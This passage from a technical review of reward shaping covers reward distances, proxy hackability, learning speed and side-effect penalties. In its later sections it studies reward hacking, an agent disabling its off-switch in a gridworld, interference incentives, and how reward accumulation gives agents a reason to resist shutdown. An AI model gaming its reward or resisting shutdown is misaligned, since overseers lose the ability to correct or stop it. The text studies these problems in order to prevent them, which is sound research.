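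Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on simulated robots, with 30 runs per method. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, the learner had difficulty both with and without potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. The gain was small for one robot, and for another HuRL may have settled on a worse policy. Cheng and colleagues tuned HuRL's schedule for λ separately in each environment, after tuning the underlying learner, so HuRL had more settings fitted to the task. On a hopping robot, a nearly constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and values above 0.98 did worse. If λ is held constant at 0.95, the bias may remain, so the quality of h still matters at the end of training.

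### Distances between reward functions

The designer can tighten the basic bound by removing a potential-based part from F before measuring its range, since that part cannot affect the ranking of policies. For the bonus of 0.5, take Φ(A) = −0.263 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. After subtracting this shaping reward, both moves between A and B earn about 0.237, and finishing still earns 0. The range shrinks from 0.5 to 0.237, and the bound from 5 to 2.37.

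Reward distances apply the same idea to any two reward functions. Their main use is to check a reward learned from data, such as human preferences, against a trusted one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in three steps:

1. For each state s, compute m(s), the average reward for leaving s with a random action to a random next state. Replace R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s), minus a constant that makes the average zero. Any potential-based shaping in R changes m in a way that cancels it.
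2. Draw transitions from a chosen "coverage" distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. This removes differences of scale.
3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

Let D be the distance between R and another reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the other reward loses at most

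16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

of the return from R, where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of R. The constant K measures coverage: no transition may be more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy, at any time step, as it is in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in every environment that meets this condition.

In the A–B environment, the distance between R and R + F is 0.10 for the bonus of 0.2 and 0.23 for the bonus of 0.5. This calculation treats the end as a third state, weights all nine ordered pairs of states equally, and gives impossible moves a reward of 0. For the bonus of 0.5, K is 9 and the bound exceeds 100, while the true loss is 0.9.

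Poor coverage can also make the distance misleading. Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Measured on transitions from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a learned reward. Agents trained on the learned reward had an average return of −5.5, almost as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward, but agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. Adding transitions from an expert policy to the random ones raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

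The averages in step 1 include moves that cannot happen, to which a learned reward may assign arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore proposes a variant, DARD, that draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities. According to Skalse and colleagues, rewards for impossible moves can still affect DARD, and DARD has no regret bound.

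Their own STARC distances also depend on the environment. They standardise each reward in two steps and then compare the results:

1. Remove both potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states. One way is to choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replace each reward by Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which the action beats that policy's average.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
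3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards with an ordinary norm, such as the root of the summed squares.

In the A–B environment, only the choice in B remains after step 1. With the bonus of 0.2, finishing is still better than going back, so R and R + F have the same standardised form and a distance of 0. With the bonus of 0.5, the signs reverse and the distance is at its maximum. STARC therefore distinguishes the harmless bonus from the harmful one, whereas EPIC gives both a positive distance. A positive distance for the bonus of 0.2 is reasonable if the designer does not know the environment, because that bonus changes the optimum in other environments.

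Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. More generally, if a second reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

U × (highest task return − lowest task return) × distance.

They also prove a matching lower bound, which is that some such switch loses at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants for the given environment. The theorems show that these constants exist but do not give their values, so a measured distance does not directly give a limit in units of task return.

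They criticize EPIC because its bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Adding a huge potential to R makes ‖R‖ huge without changing the loss or the EPIC distance, so the bound becomes useless. They prove that EPIC cannot support an upper bound of the STARC form in any environment. EPIC lacks a lower bound partly because it is meant to compare rewards independently of the environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can provide a lower bound for all environments, since no policy loses anything in an environment where actions have no effect, for example.

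In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates for three rewards that were not equivalent were higher still, so the ranking was correct. But estimates this noisy cannot support a numerical guarantee.

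### Why almost every auxiliary reward is hackable

A designer might hope for a stronger property, that the task return never falls when training raises the total return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and as unhackable otherwise. A pair can still be unhackable if one function gives two policies equal returns and the other does not.

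Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 per room, but the proxy, the reward used in training, counts only the attic and the bedroom. This pair is unhackable over the eight possible combinations. A higher proxy reward requires cleaning at least one more of the counted rooms, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic gives a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward.

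Even the proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms can rank policies wrongly when they make random choices. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is simple for agents that may choose randomly between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. If a pair is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two with different probabilities produces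 every return in between. Suppose a third policy has the same return as the mixture with a 40 per cent chance of the best policy under the first reward, but the one with a 60 per cent chance under the second. The 50 per cent mixture then has a higher return than the third policy under the first reward and a lower return under the second, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, the percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the rankings are identical.

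With an auxiliary reward F, the proxy is R + F. In a known environment, only the harmless transformations listed earlier preserve the whole ranking of policies, so any other F either reverses the order of some pair of policies or ranks all policies equally.

The theorem still applies to the set of policies within a small margin of the best and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because each contains every small variation of some policy. But if a finite set contains at least two policies that visit states and actions differently, then for every reward function there is another that forms an unhackable pair with it, is not equivalent to it, and does not rank all policies equally. One can find such a function by gradually changing the original reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, and stopping when two policies that were ranked differently first become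 tied. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, since that set is finite, but it does not show that a particular R + F is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the one optimal for its proxy and a reference policy, so a single comparison determines whether the proxy is hackable.

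Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no learner would encounter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" as a test of a reasonable proxy. One relaxation Skalse and colleagues suggest is to ignore reversals that lose less than some amount of task return. The basic bound already gives such a guarantee. Its derivation works for any two policies, so whenever R + F ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most (Fmax − Fmin)/(1 − γ) in task return.

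### Tuning the weight by measured task return

Designers who cannot obtain a useful bound often adjust the auxiliary reward until the trained agent does well at the task. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, automate this by training on

R + z(s, a)F(s, a),

where z is an adjustable weight for each state and action. An inner loop improves the policy on this sum, and an outer loop changes z to increase the task return of the resulting policy. In tests on a pole-balancing task and simulated robots, Hu and colleagues report that the method exploited helpful shaping rewards and ignored harmful ones or even made them helpful, which is possible because z can be negative.

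If both loops found exact optima, the result would be optimal for the task, because z = 0 is one of the choices and leaves only R. But this argument holds for any F and says nothing about what the actual procedure finds. To adjust z, the outer loop needs to know how the trained policy would respond to a small change in the weights. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient that contains this response, then approximate the response in three ways:

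- They give the weights to the policy as an input, so that they can differentiate through it.
- They trace the effect of the weights through the latest policy update.
- They carry an estimate of that effect forward through all earlier updates.

None of these comes with a proof that the procedure reaches the task's optimum.

The A–B environment shows how such a search can stall. With a bonus of 0.5 and a single weight z, a perfectly trained agent earns 0.9 from A when z is below about 0.42 and 0 when z is above it. If the search starts at z = 1, a small change in z does not change the task return, so the gradient is zero. An agent that still acts partly at random would give a nonzero gradient, but its size depends on how far training has progressed.

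At the threshold, looping and finishing are equally good in the inner problem, so that weight does not determine a single task return. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore requires either that all optimal policies of the inner problem have the same task return or that a rule selects one of them.

Tuning the weight is thus a selection procedure, which Bahrpeyma places in class G4. Fresh test episodes can add a statistical guarantee about the selected policy. For example, if task returns lie between 0 and 1, the average over 1,000 independent episodes is within about 0.043 of the policy's true expected return with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee does not bound how much better another policy could do.

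## Proving that shaping makes learning faster

The guarantees so far concern the policy that training should end with. Proving that shaping makes learning faster requires a separate argument, because a potential can meet every condition for exact invariance and still prevent a learner from ever reaching the goal.

### A valid potential that stops learning

Take a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with the goal to the right of square 4. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The agent starts in square 2. It can move left or right, except in square 1, where it can only move right. It uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5, always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and breaks ties at random.

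Without shaping, all the agent's estimates stay at 0 until it first reaches the goal, so it moves at random and takes 15 steps on average to get there.

Now suppose the potential is 0, −1, −2 and −3 in squares 1 to 4, and 0 at the goal. The optimal policy is still to go right. Wiewiora proved that the agent behaves as if it had no shaping and had started with each square's potential as its estimate for both actions there. If it first goes right from square 2, the target is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and its estimate for going right falls from −1 to −1.4. If it first goes left, the target is 0, and its estimate for going left rises from −1 to −0.5. Either way, it prefers left the next time. The same happens in square 3.

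The agent therefore reaches the goal only if it goes right on its first visits to squares 2, 3 and 4, which happens with probability 1/8. Otherwise it ends up moving between squares 1 and 2 forever, because its estimate for going left from square 2 never falls back to −1.

| Potential in squares 1 to 4 | Steps until the agent first reaches the goal |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15 on average |
| −3, −2, −1, 0 | 6 on average, at most 9 |
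| 0, −1, −2, −3 | 3 with probability 1/8, otherwise never |

Some random exploration would eventually get the agent unstuck, but if it acts at random in a tenth of its steps, it at first has only a 1 in 20 chance of going right on each visit to square 2.

### The ideal potential

In the two-state example, a potential equal to the optimal value function V\* gave every optimal action a reward of 0 and every mistake an immediate penalty.

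Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, give a one-line proof that this holds in general. The expected shaped reward of an action is

E[R + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − max Q\*(s, a′),

which is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. Learning therefore splits into a separate one-step choice in each state.

An agent that knows V\* has nearly solved the task, even without shaping. If it also knows the transition probabilities and rewards, it can compute the right-hand side for each action and pick the best. Otherwise it has to try the actions, several times each if their outcomes are random, but it never has to wait for a distant reward. A proof that learning is fast with this potential therefore assumes most of what the agent was supposed to learn.

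Zou and colleagues call this potential optimal for learning efficiency, but their proof establishes only the sign of the expected reward. It doesn't count how many samples a learner needs, and that number can still be large. Müller and Kudenko used V\* as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid and varied the initial Q-values. Agents that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become stable, because an untried action looked as good as one they already knew to be optimal. A start slightly below 0 worked best. (The text gives this value as 0.01, but calls it pessimistic, so −0.01 is presumably meant.)

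If action values start at 1, trying any action at first lowers its estimated value, so the agent keeps switching actions. If they start at −1, even a mistake can raise the estimated value of the action taken. The update target is then −γ minus the size of the penalty, which is above −1 if the penalty is smaller than 1 − γ, as it often is far from the goal.

In practice, V\* has to be approximated from another source. Zou and colleagues learn an approximation from many similar tasks, such as different mazes, and use it as the potential in new tasks. They report much faster learning, but a designer with a single new task has no such collection to learn from.

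### Shortening the wait for useful feedback

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) analyses the cases between no guidance and perfect guidance. Its central quantity is the reward horizon H, the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to identify the best first action. With V\* as the potential, H is 1. In a corridor with a reward only at the goal, H is 20 when the agent starts 20 steps away.

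The task is episodic, with one starting state and at most L actions per episode. Laud and DeJong define the critical region as the set of states that the optimal policy can reach. If outcomes are deterministic, this region contains only the states along one route, however large the environment is. H counts as the reward horizon only if looking H steps ahead gives the right first action everywhere in this region and the noise in the returns is not too large compared with the differences between plans.

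Their algorithm, which has to know H in advance, works as follows:

1. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, it tries out the plans of length H from there, one per visit.
2. After enough trials, it fixes the first action of the best plan and marks the state as known.
3. In known states, it takes the fixed action, which brings it to the next unfamiliar state on the route.
4. It stops after a long enough run of episodes that visit only known states.

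In every episode, the agent therefore either learns about an unfamiliar state or gains evidence that its current policy is good enough. States off the route never need to become known, so the bound on the number of episodes does not depend on the total number of states. For an approximate critical region of C states, the bound grows roughly as C ln C. It also grows with 1/p, where p is the probability of reaching the least likely of these states, so a region with few states can still take a long time to learn if one of them is hard to reach.

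The potential gain from shaping comes from having fewer plans to try. With two actions and deterministic outcomes, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) plans of 20 steps, but only 32 of five steps and two of one step. Shaping that reduces H from 20 to 5 therefore cuts the trials needed at the start of the corridor by a factor of more than 30,000.

Laud and DeJong's count of policies, kᴴ⁻¹|A|ᴴ, is too low when outcomes are random. Here |A| is the number of actions, k is the number of possible outcomes of each, and H is the number of steps. With two actions, two outcomes and three steps, the formula gives 32. The true number is 2⁷ = 128, because a policy can choose a different action after each outcome and so specifies up to seven choices. The corrected count still doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but it grows much faster with H.

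The theorem also concerns the best policy for the reward the agent receives. A plain bonus could shorten the horizon and lead the agent quickly to the wrong policy, so a designer needs an invariance guarantee as well.

Laud and DeJong tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary Q-learning, which makes no explicit use of H. They took a shaping reward that had worked well before and gave it after every action, or as an average after every five or 15 actions. Over ten runs of each version, the average distance walked first reached 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with the reward given every action, 2,700 with every five actions, 4,500 with every 15, and 7,000 without shaping. This supports the link between shorter delays and faster learning, although the theorem does not cover Q-learning.

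### Potentials that must not underestimate

Trying every plan wastes experience if the agent can learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined shaping with R-max, the planning algorithm introduced earlier that is optimistic about unfamiliar actions. As Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, report the result, R-max keeps its PAC limit on the number of suboptimal steps if the potential is admissible, which means that

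Φ(s) ≥ max Q\*(s, a)

in every state. The name comes from search algorithms, where an admissible estimate never makes the goal look further away than it is.

The condition is easiest to understand when the planner uses the potential, rather than the highest possible return, as its estimate for untried actions. Suppose the agent knows an action worth 0.5, and an untried action is worth 1. With Φ = 1.2, the untried action looks better, so the agent tries it. With Φ = 0.4, the known action looks better, so the agent never tries the other one. It then loses 0.5 on every visit, and the number of suboptimal steps has no bound. A potential of 0.8 is too low to be admissible, but the agent would still try the action, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the planner instead keeps its own maximum for unfamiliar states and adds the potential to it, the potential only needs to be nonnegative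 in those states, which is the weaker condition given earlier for R-max.

An admissible potential saves time by ruling out places that cannot lead to a better return. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, a designer can set Φ = 0.9ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the agent knows a ten-step route, which has a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and a side passage starts one step away at d = 11. Taking the passage can return at most 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31, so the agent never explores it. Ordinary R-max would assign the passage's untried actions a return of at least 1 and go in to try them.

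R-max keeps its PAC guarantee under shaping, but this result alone does not prove a smaller bound, because any reduction depends on how many places the particular potential rules out.

Grześ and Kudenko construct such potentials automatically. Their program plans in an imaginary environment where there are no obstacles and every action works as intended, and it uses the resulting values as the potential. It then refines this environment with the agent's experience. Early samples can make the estimates too low, so if no new action becomes familiar for a set number of episodes, the program strengthens the no-obstacle assumption and plans again. The starting potential is admissible only if accidents never help the agent. For example, if the agent could slip through a hole and land next to the goal, a plan that assumed no slips might underestimate the true value.

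### Ruling out states with a rough value estimate

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved a bound that does shrink as the guidance improves. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, learns a model of a task with finitely many states and episodes of H steps. (H is now the episode length, not the reward horizon.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is no discount, and the algorithm knows the reward function. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value and a factor β ≥ 1 such that

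V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state.

The algorithm uses Ṽ to scale a count-based exploration bonus, which would otherwise have to allow for returns as large as H, and to cap its own value estimate for each state at βṼ(s). It never adds Ṽ to the reward, so the theorem does not cover a learner that simply receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as extra reward.

Suppose an agent first chooses between two halls with one-way doors, one worth 40 and the other 20. Suppose also that Ṽ is exactly right, but the designer trusts it only to within a factor of β = 1.5. The cap for the worse hall is then 1.5 × 20 = 30, which is 10 below the value of the better hall. Whenever an action's cap is below the value of the best action by some margin Δ, the algorithm eventually stops choosing that action. Here, the bonuses almost certainly keep the estimate for the better door at 40 or above, while the estimate for the worse door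 falls towards 30 as its bonus shrinks. Once the worse door's estimate is below 40, the agent never enters that hall again, so the states inside no longer matter.

If the worse hall were worth 30, its cap would be 45 and the algorithm could not rule it out this way. With an estimate of this quality, this kind of pruning works only on mistakes that reduce the return by more than a third.

Gupta and colleagues bound the total regret after T episodes, up to a constant factor, by

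H × βṼmax × √(N|A|Tℓ)

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. Here Ṽmax is the largest value of Ṽ, N is the number of states that the algorithm cannot rule out, and ℓ is a logarithm of the other quantities. For a given average regret per episode, the required T is roughly proportional to the square of H × βṼmax and to N.

Suppose H is 100, there are four actions, and each hall has 5,000 states, counting the same place at two different times as two states. Without guidance, the algorithm can assume only that returns are at most 100.

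| What the algorithm knows | βṼmax | States left | Episodes needed, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range of rewards | 100 | 10,000 | 100% |
| No return exceeds 40 | 40 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Ṽ with β = 1.5 | 60 | 5,000 | 18% |
| Both | 40 | 5,000 | 8% |

In the second row, Ṽ is 40 everywhere and β = 1, which gives the agent no direction. This still does slightly better than the detailed estimate, because most of the improvement in the bound comes from knowing the size of the returns. Ruling out half the states only halves the number of episodes. The benefit from direction is larger in environments where almost all states lie behind a few bad choices.

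The absolute numbers are far too large to plan with. An agent that never earns anything has a regret of 40 per episode. Even if the hidden constant is 1 and the failure parameter δ is 0.01, the bound in the last row only falls below that after about 8 billion episodes. With the published bonus formula, the agent would have to enter the worse hall about 40,000 times before giving up on it. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what makes shaping useful than about how long training will take.

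In tabular mazes, the full algorithm had lower regret than the unshaped version. Limiting the value estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonus. The gain was large when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal, and small in a single corridor, where there was no wrong branch to rule out. Gupta and colleagues made Ṽ by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the experiments show what happens with good guidance but not how to get it.

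If β is too small, the optimism no longer holds, just as in R-max with an inadmissible potential. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested a procedure that picks β during training by comparing the returns from several candidates. It did about as well as using a β known in advance, though it compared less well as β increased.

### How much a potential can save a good explorer

How much shaping can help also depends on how well the learner explores without it. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) studies UCRL2, an optimistic model-based algorithm for undiscounted tasks that never end. UCRL2's regret bound grows with the largest total shortfall in reward on a trip between two states, where each step's shortfall is the highest possible reward minus the reward received. Potential-based shaping changes this total, but in a large class of tasks it can at most halve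 the maximum.

The reason is another telescoping sum. With F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), shaping lowers the cost of a trip from x to y by Φ(y) − Φ(x) and raises the cost of the return trip by the same amount. If the two costs are 100 and 10, a potential can make both 55, but it cannot change their total of 110, so the larger cost is always at least 55, provided that the highest possible reward stays the same.

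Laud and DeJong's much larger savings are consistent with this. Their algorithm searches through plans by brute force, so better feedback saves it an enormous amount of work, whereas UCRL2 already directs its own exploration.

### Potentials from data, and neural networks

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) obtains the required value bounds from records of other agents' behaviour instead of from a designer. Such records can mislead if those agents saw something that the data leave out. For example, if drivers took a shortcut only when they saw it was clear, the records would make the shortcut look safer than it is. Li and colleagues therefore compute upper bounds on the optimal values that allow for such hidden influences, and use these bounds as the potential. They prove a better regret bound for a learner that explores optimistically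 without building a model. The bound depends on the action gaps, so it is tighter when bad actions are clearly worse than the best one.

*Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) uses learned lower bounds as well as upper ones, so the agent can discard an action as soon as its upper bound is less than another action's lower bound. In the example with the two halls, if the better hall had a lower bound of 35, the agent could rule out a hall with an upper bound of 30 before entering either.

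The bounds of Laud and DeJong, Asmuth and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues all rely on counting visits to individual states, so they don't cover neural networks, which generalise from one state to another. For neural networks, the evidence on speed is mostly experimental. Adamczyk and colleagues, for example, proved that their method converges but showed faster learning only in experiments. In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved the relationship between how fast a shaping reward adapts and how stable the learner remains.

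Experiments with neural networks don't always show a large gain either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and finds that the potential-based version converges only marginally faster. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune.

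## Auxiliary rewards that are meant to change the optimum

Some designers add an auxiliary reward because the optimal policy for the task reward is not the one they want. If a vase stands on a robot's shortest path and the task reward counts only reaching the goal, the optimal policy breaks the vase. A proof of policy invariance would show that the auxiliary reward fails to fix this, because the same policy would remain optimal.

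Suppose a designer tries to protect the vase with a potential of −1 when it is broken and 0 when it is intact, with γ = 0.9. Breaking the vase earns 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. On every later step the vase is still broken, so the agent earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. Discounted back to the moment of breaking, these payments are worth

0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9,

so the agent gets the whole fine back. If the episode ends, a terminal potential of 0 refunds the rest on the last step. The penalty may steer a learner away from the vase early in training, but it cannot protect the vase at the optimum.

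A penalty for breaking the vase can change the optimal policy if later shaping rewards don't cancel it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the goal gives a reward of 1, and the agent reaches it in three steps through the vase or five steps around it. The returns are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so any penalty above 0.154 for breaking the vase on the first step makes the detour optimal. Leaving the terminal potential at −1 when the vase is broken also works, because this subtracts 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 from the return of the short route. Ordinary shaping avoids such terminal potentials because they can change the optimal policy, but here that change is intended. The bound on lost task return still holds, and the designer accepts the loss to keep the vase intact.

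With such a penalty, the designer has to anticipate the vase and everything else the agent might damage. Two methods instead derive the penalty from what the agent is able to do.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and learns the optimal Q-values Qᵢ for each of them. The penalty measures how much an action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

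Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then trains on

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Scale(s) is, in the experiments, the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

For example, let one auxiliary reward give 1 per step while the vase is intact, and another give 1 per step regardless. At γ = 0.9, each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers the first to 1, so the penalty before scaling is 9, and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 9/20 ≈ 0.30, which is more than it gains from the shortcut. Once the vase is broken, doing nothing would not mend it, so AUP adds no further penalty for the break, but it doesn't reverse the original penalty either.

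Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning on this reward converges with probability 1, even though the agent is still learning the Qᵢ that define the penalty. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. It guarantees that the penalty converges, but not that the final policy leaves the vase intact.

The evidence about side effects comes from five small gridworlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet that was already moving. With 30 random auxiliary rewards, a Q-learning agent did well in every gridworld except the one with the off-switch. Five random rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model did well in all five gridworlds.

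The one-step comparison fails in the off-switch case. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the agent is on, and the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it immediately has value 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing for one step has value γ/(1 − γ), because the optimal policy for this auxiliary reward disables the switch on the next step. The penalty is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. The planning agent avoids this problem by comparing the action with several steps of doing nothing.

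The method is also sensitive to the choice of λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces all the auxiliary returns to 0, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and sets λ while the system runs. It uses conformal methods, which adjust a threshold in response to observed errors, to obtain finite-sample guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee is closer to what a user wants than a guarantee of convergence, but a low rate still permits occasional bad outcomes, which may be irreversible.

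### Keeping future tasks possible

A broken vase matters partly because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this idea into an auxiliary reward for being in state s:

β × D(s) × Σ p(i) E[γᴺ].

The sum is over possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. Here p(i) is the probability of task i, N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the task's goal from s, and β is a weight. D(s) is 1 in terminal states and 1 − γ elsewhere.

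These values of D make the penalty permanent. If breaking the vase lowers the sum by d for the rest of the episode, the agent loses (1 − γ)βd on each remaining step and βd at the end. Discounted to the moment the vase breaks, these losses total βd no matter when the episode ends.

However, this reward also gives the agent a reason to stop others from reducing its options, for example by taking food away from a person who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They illustrate it with two states, where the default action leads irreversibly from the first to the second, but the agent can choose to stay in the first. At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers to stay unless a future task in the second state is at least ten times as likely as one in the first.

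To remove the incentive, they introduce an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the real agent would need N steps to reach the goal of a future task and the reference agent would need N₀, the real agent's credit for that task becomes E[γ^max(N, N₀)]. They prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent with no task reward can then do no better than follow the default policy. This is because max(N, N₀) is never less than N₀, so no state can earn more credit than the state the default policy would have reached by the same step.

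The theorem leaves several cases open:

- **The agent has a task.** Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where the vase would otherwise have fallen and broken. After collecting the reward, the agent gains by putting the vase back, which restores the default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a task reward that pays in every state where the vase is intact.
- **The episode can end.** The printed proof gives every step the weight 1 − γ, but a terminal state has weight 1. If someone would eat the food at step 10, an agent that ends the episode at step 5 can keep its credit for tasks involving the food.
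- **The environment is random.** If a person walks in and breaks the vase 10 per cent of the time, the agent should compare its actions with what would have happened on this occasion, not with the average. Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

AUP avoids putting the vase back on the belt because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample to this comparison too. An agent opens a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. It would have one if the penalty compared with the start of the episode, when the door was shut.

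They tested their reward with Q-learning in gridworlds. "Sushi" measures interference with a dish on its way to a customer, and the other gridworlds count side effects such as pushing boxes into positions they can't be moved back from. The table gives averages per episode. "Reversibility" rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
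|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with default policy, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no default policy, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with default policy, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

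A reward for reversibility fails when the task itself requires an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. Taking that step loses the agent the reward, so it has no reason to be careful with the boxes. For every method, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task, so they set the strength of the protection empirically rather than deriving it from a theorem.

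*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete the tasks. A robot would lose little of this reward by putting the vase on a shelf that only the robot can reach, even though the vase's owner could no longer use it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of AUP and instead puts a constraint on harm to others ahead of the agent's own objective.

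### Making an agent neutral about shutdown

An agent that collects more reward the longer it runs has a reason to resist being switched off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose a reward intended to remove this reason. They test it in gridworlds where the agent collects coins for a fixed number of steps, which it can extend by pressing a button.

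The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row. In run i of the series, a coin of value c earns

δ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the series, and k is the number of available lengths. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, makes short and long runs equally rewarding. The scheme is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

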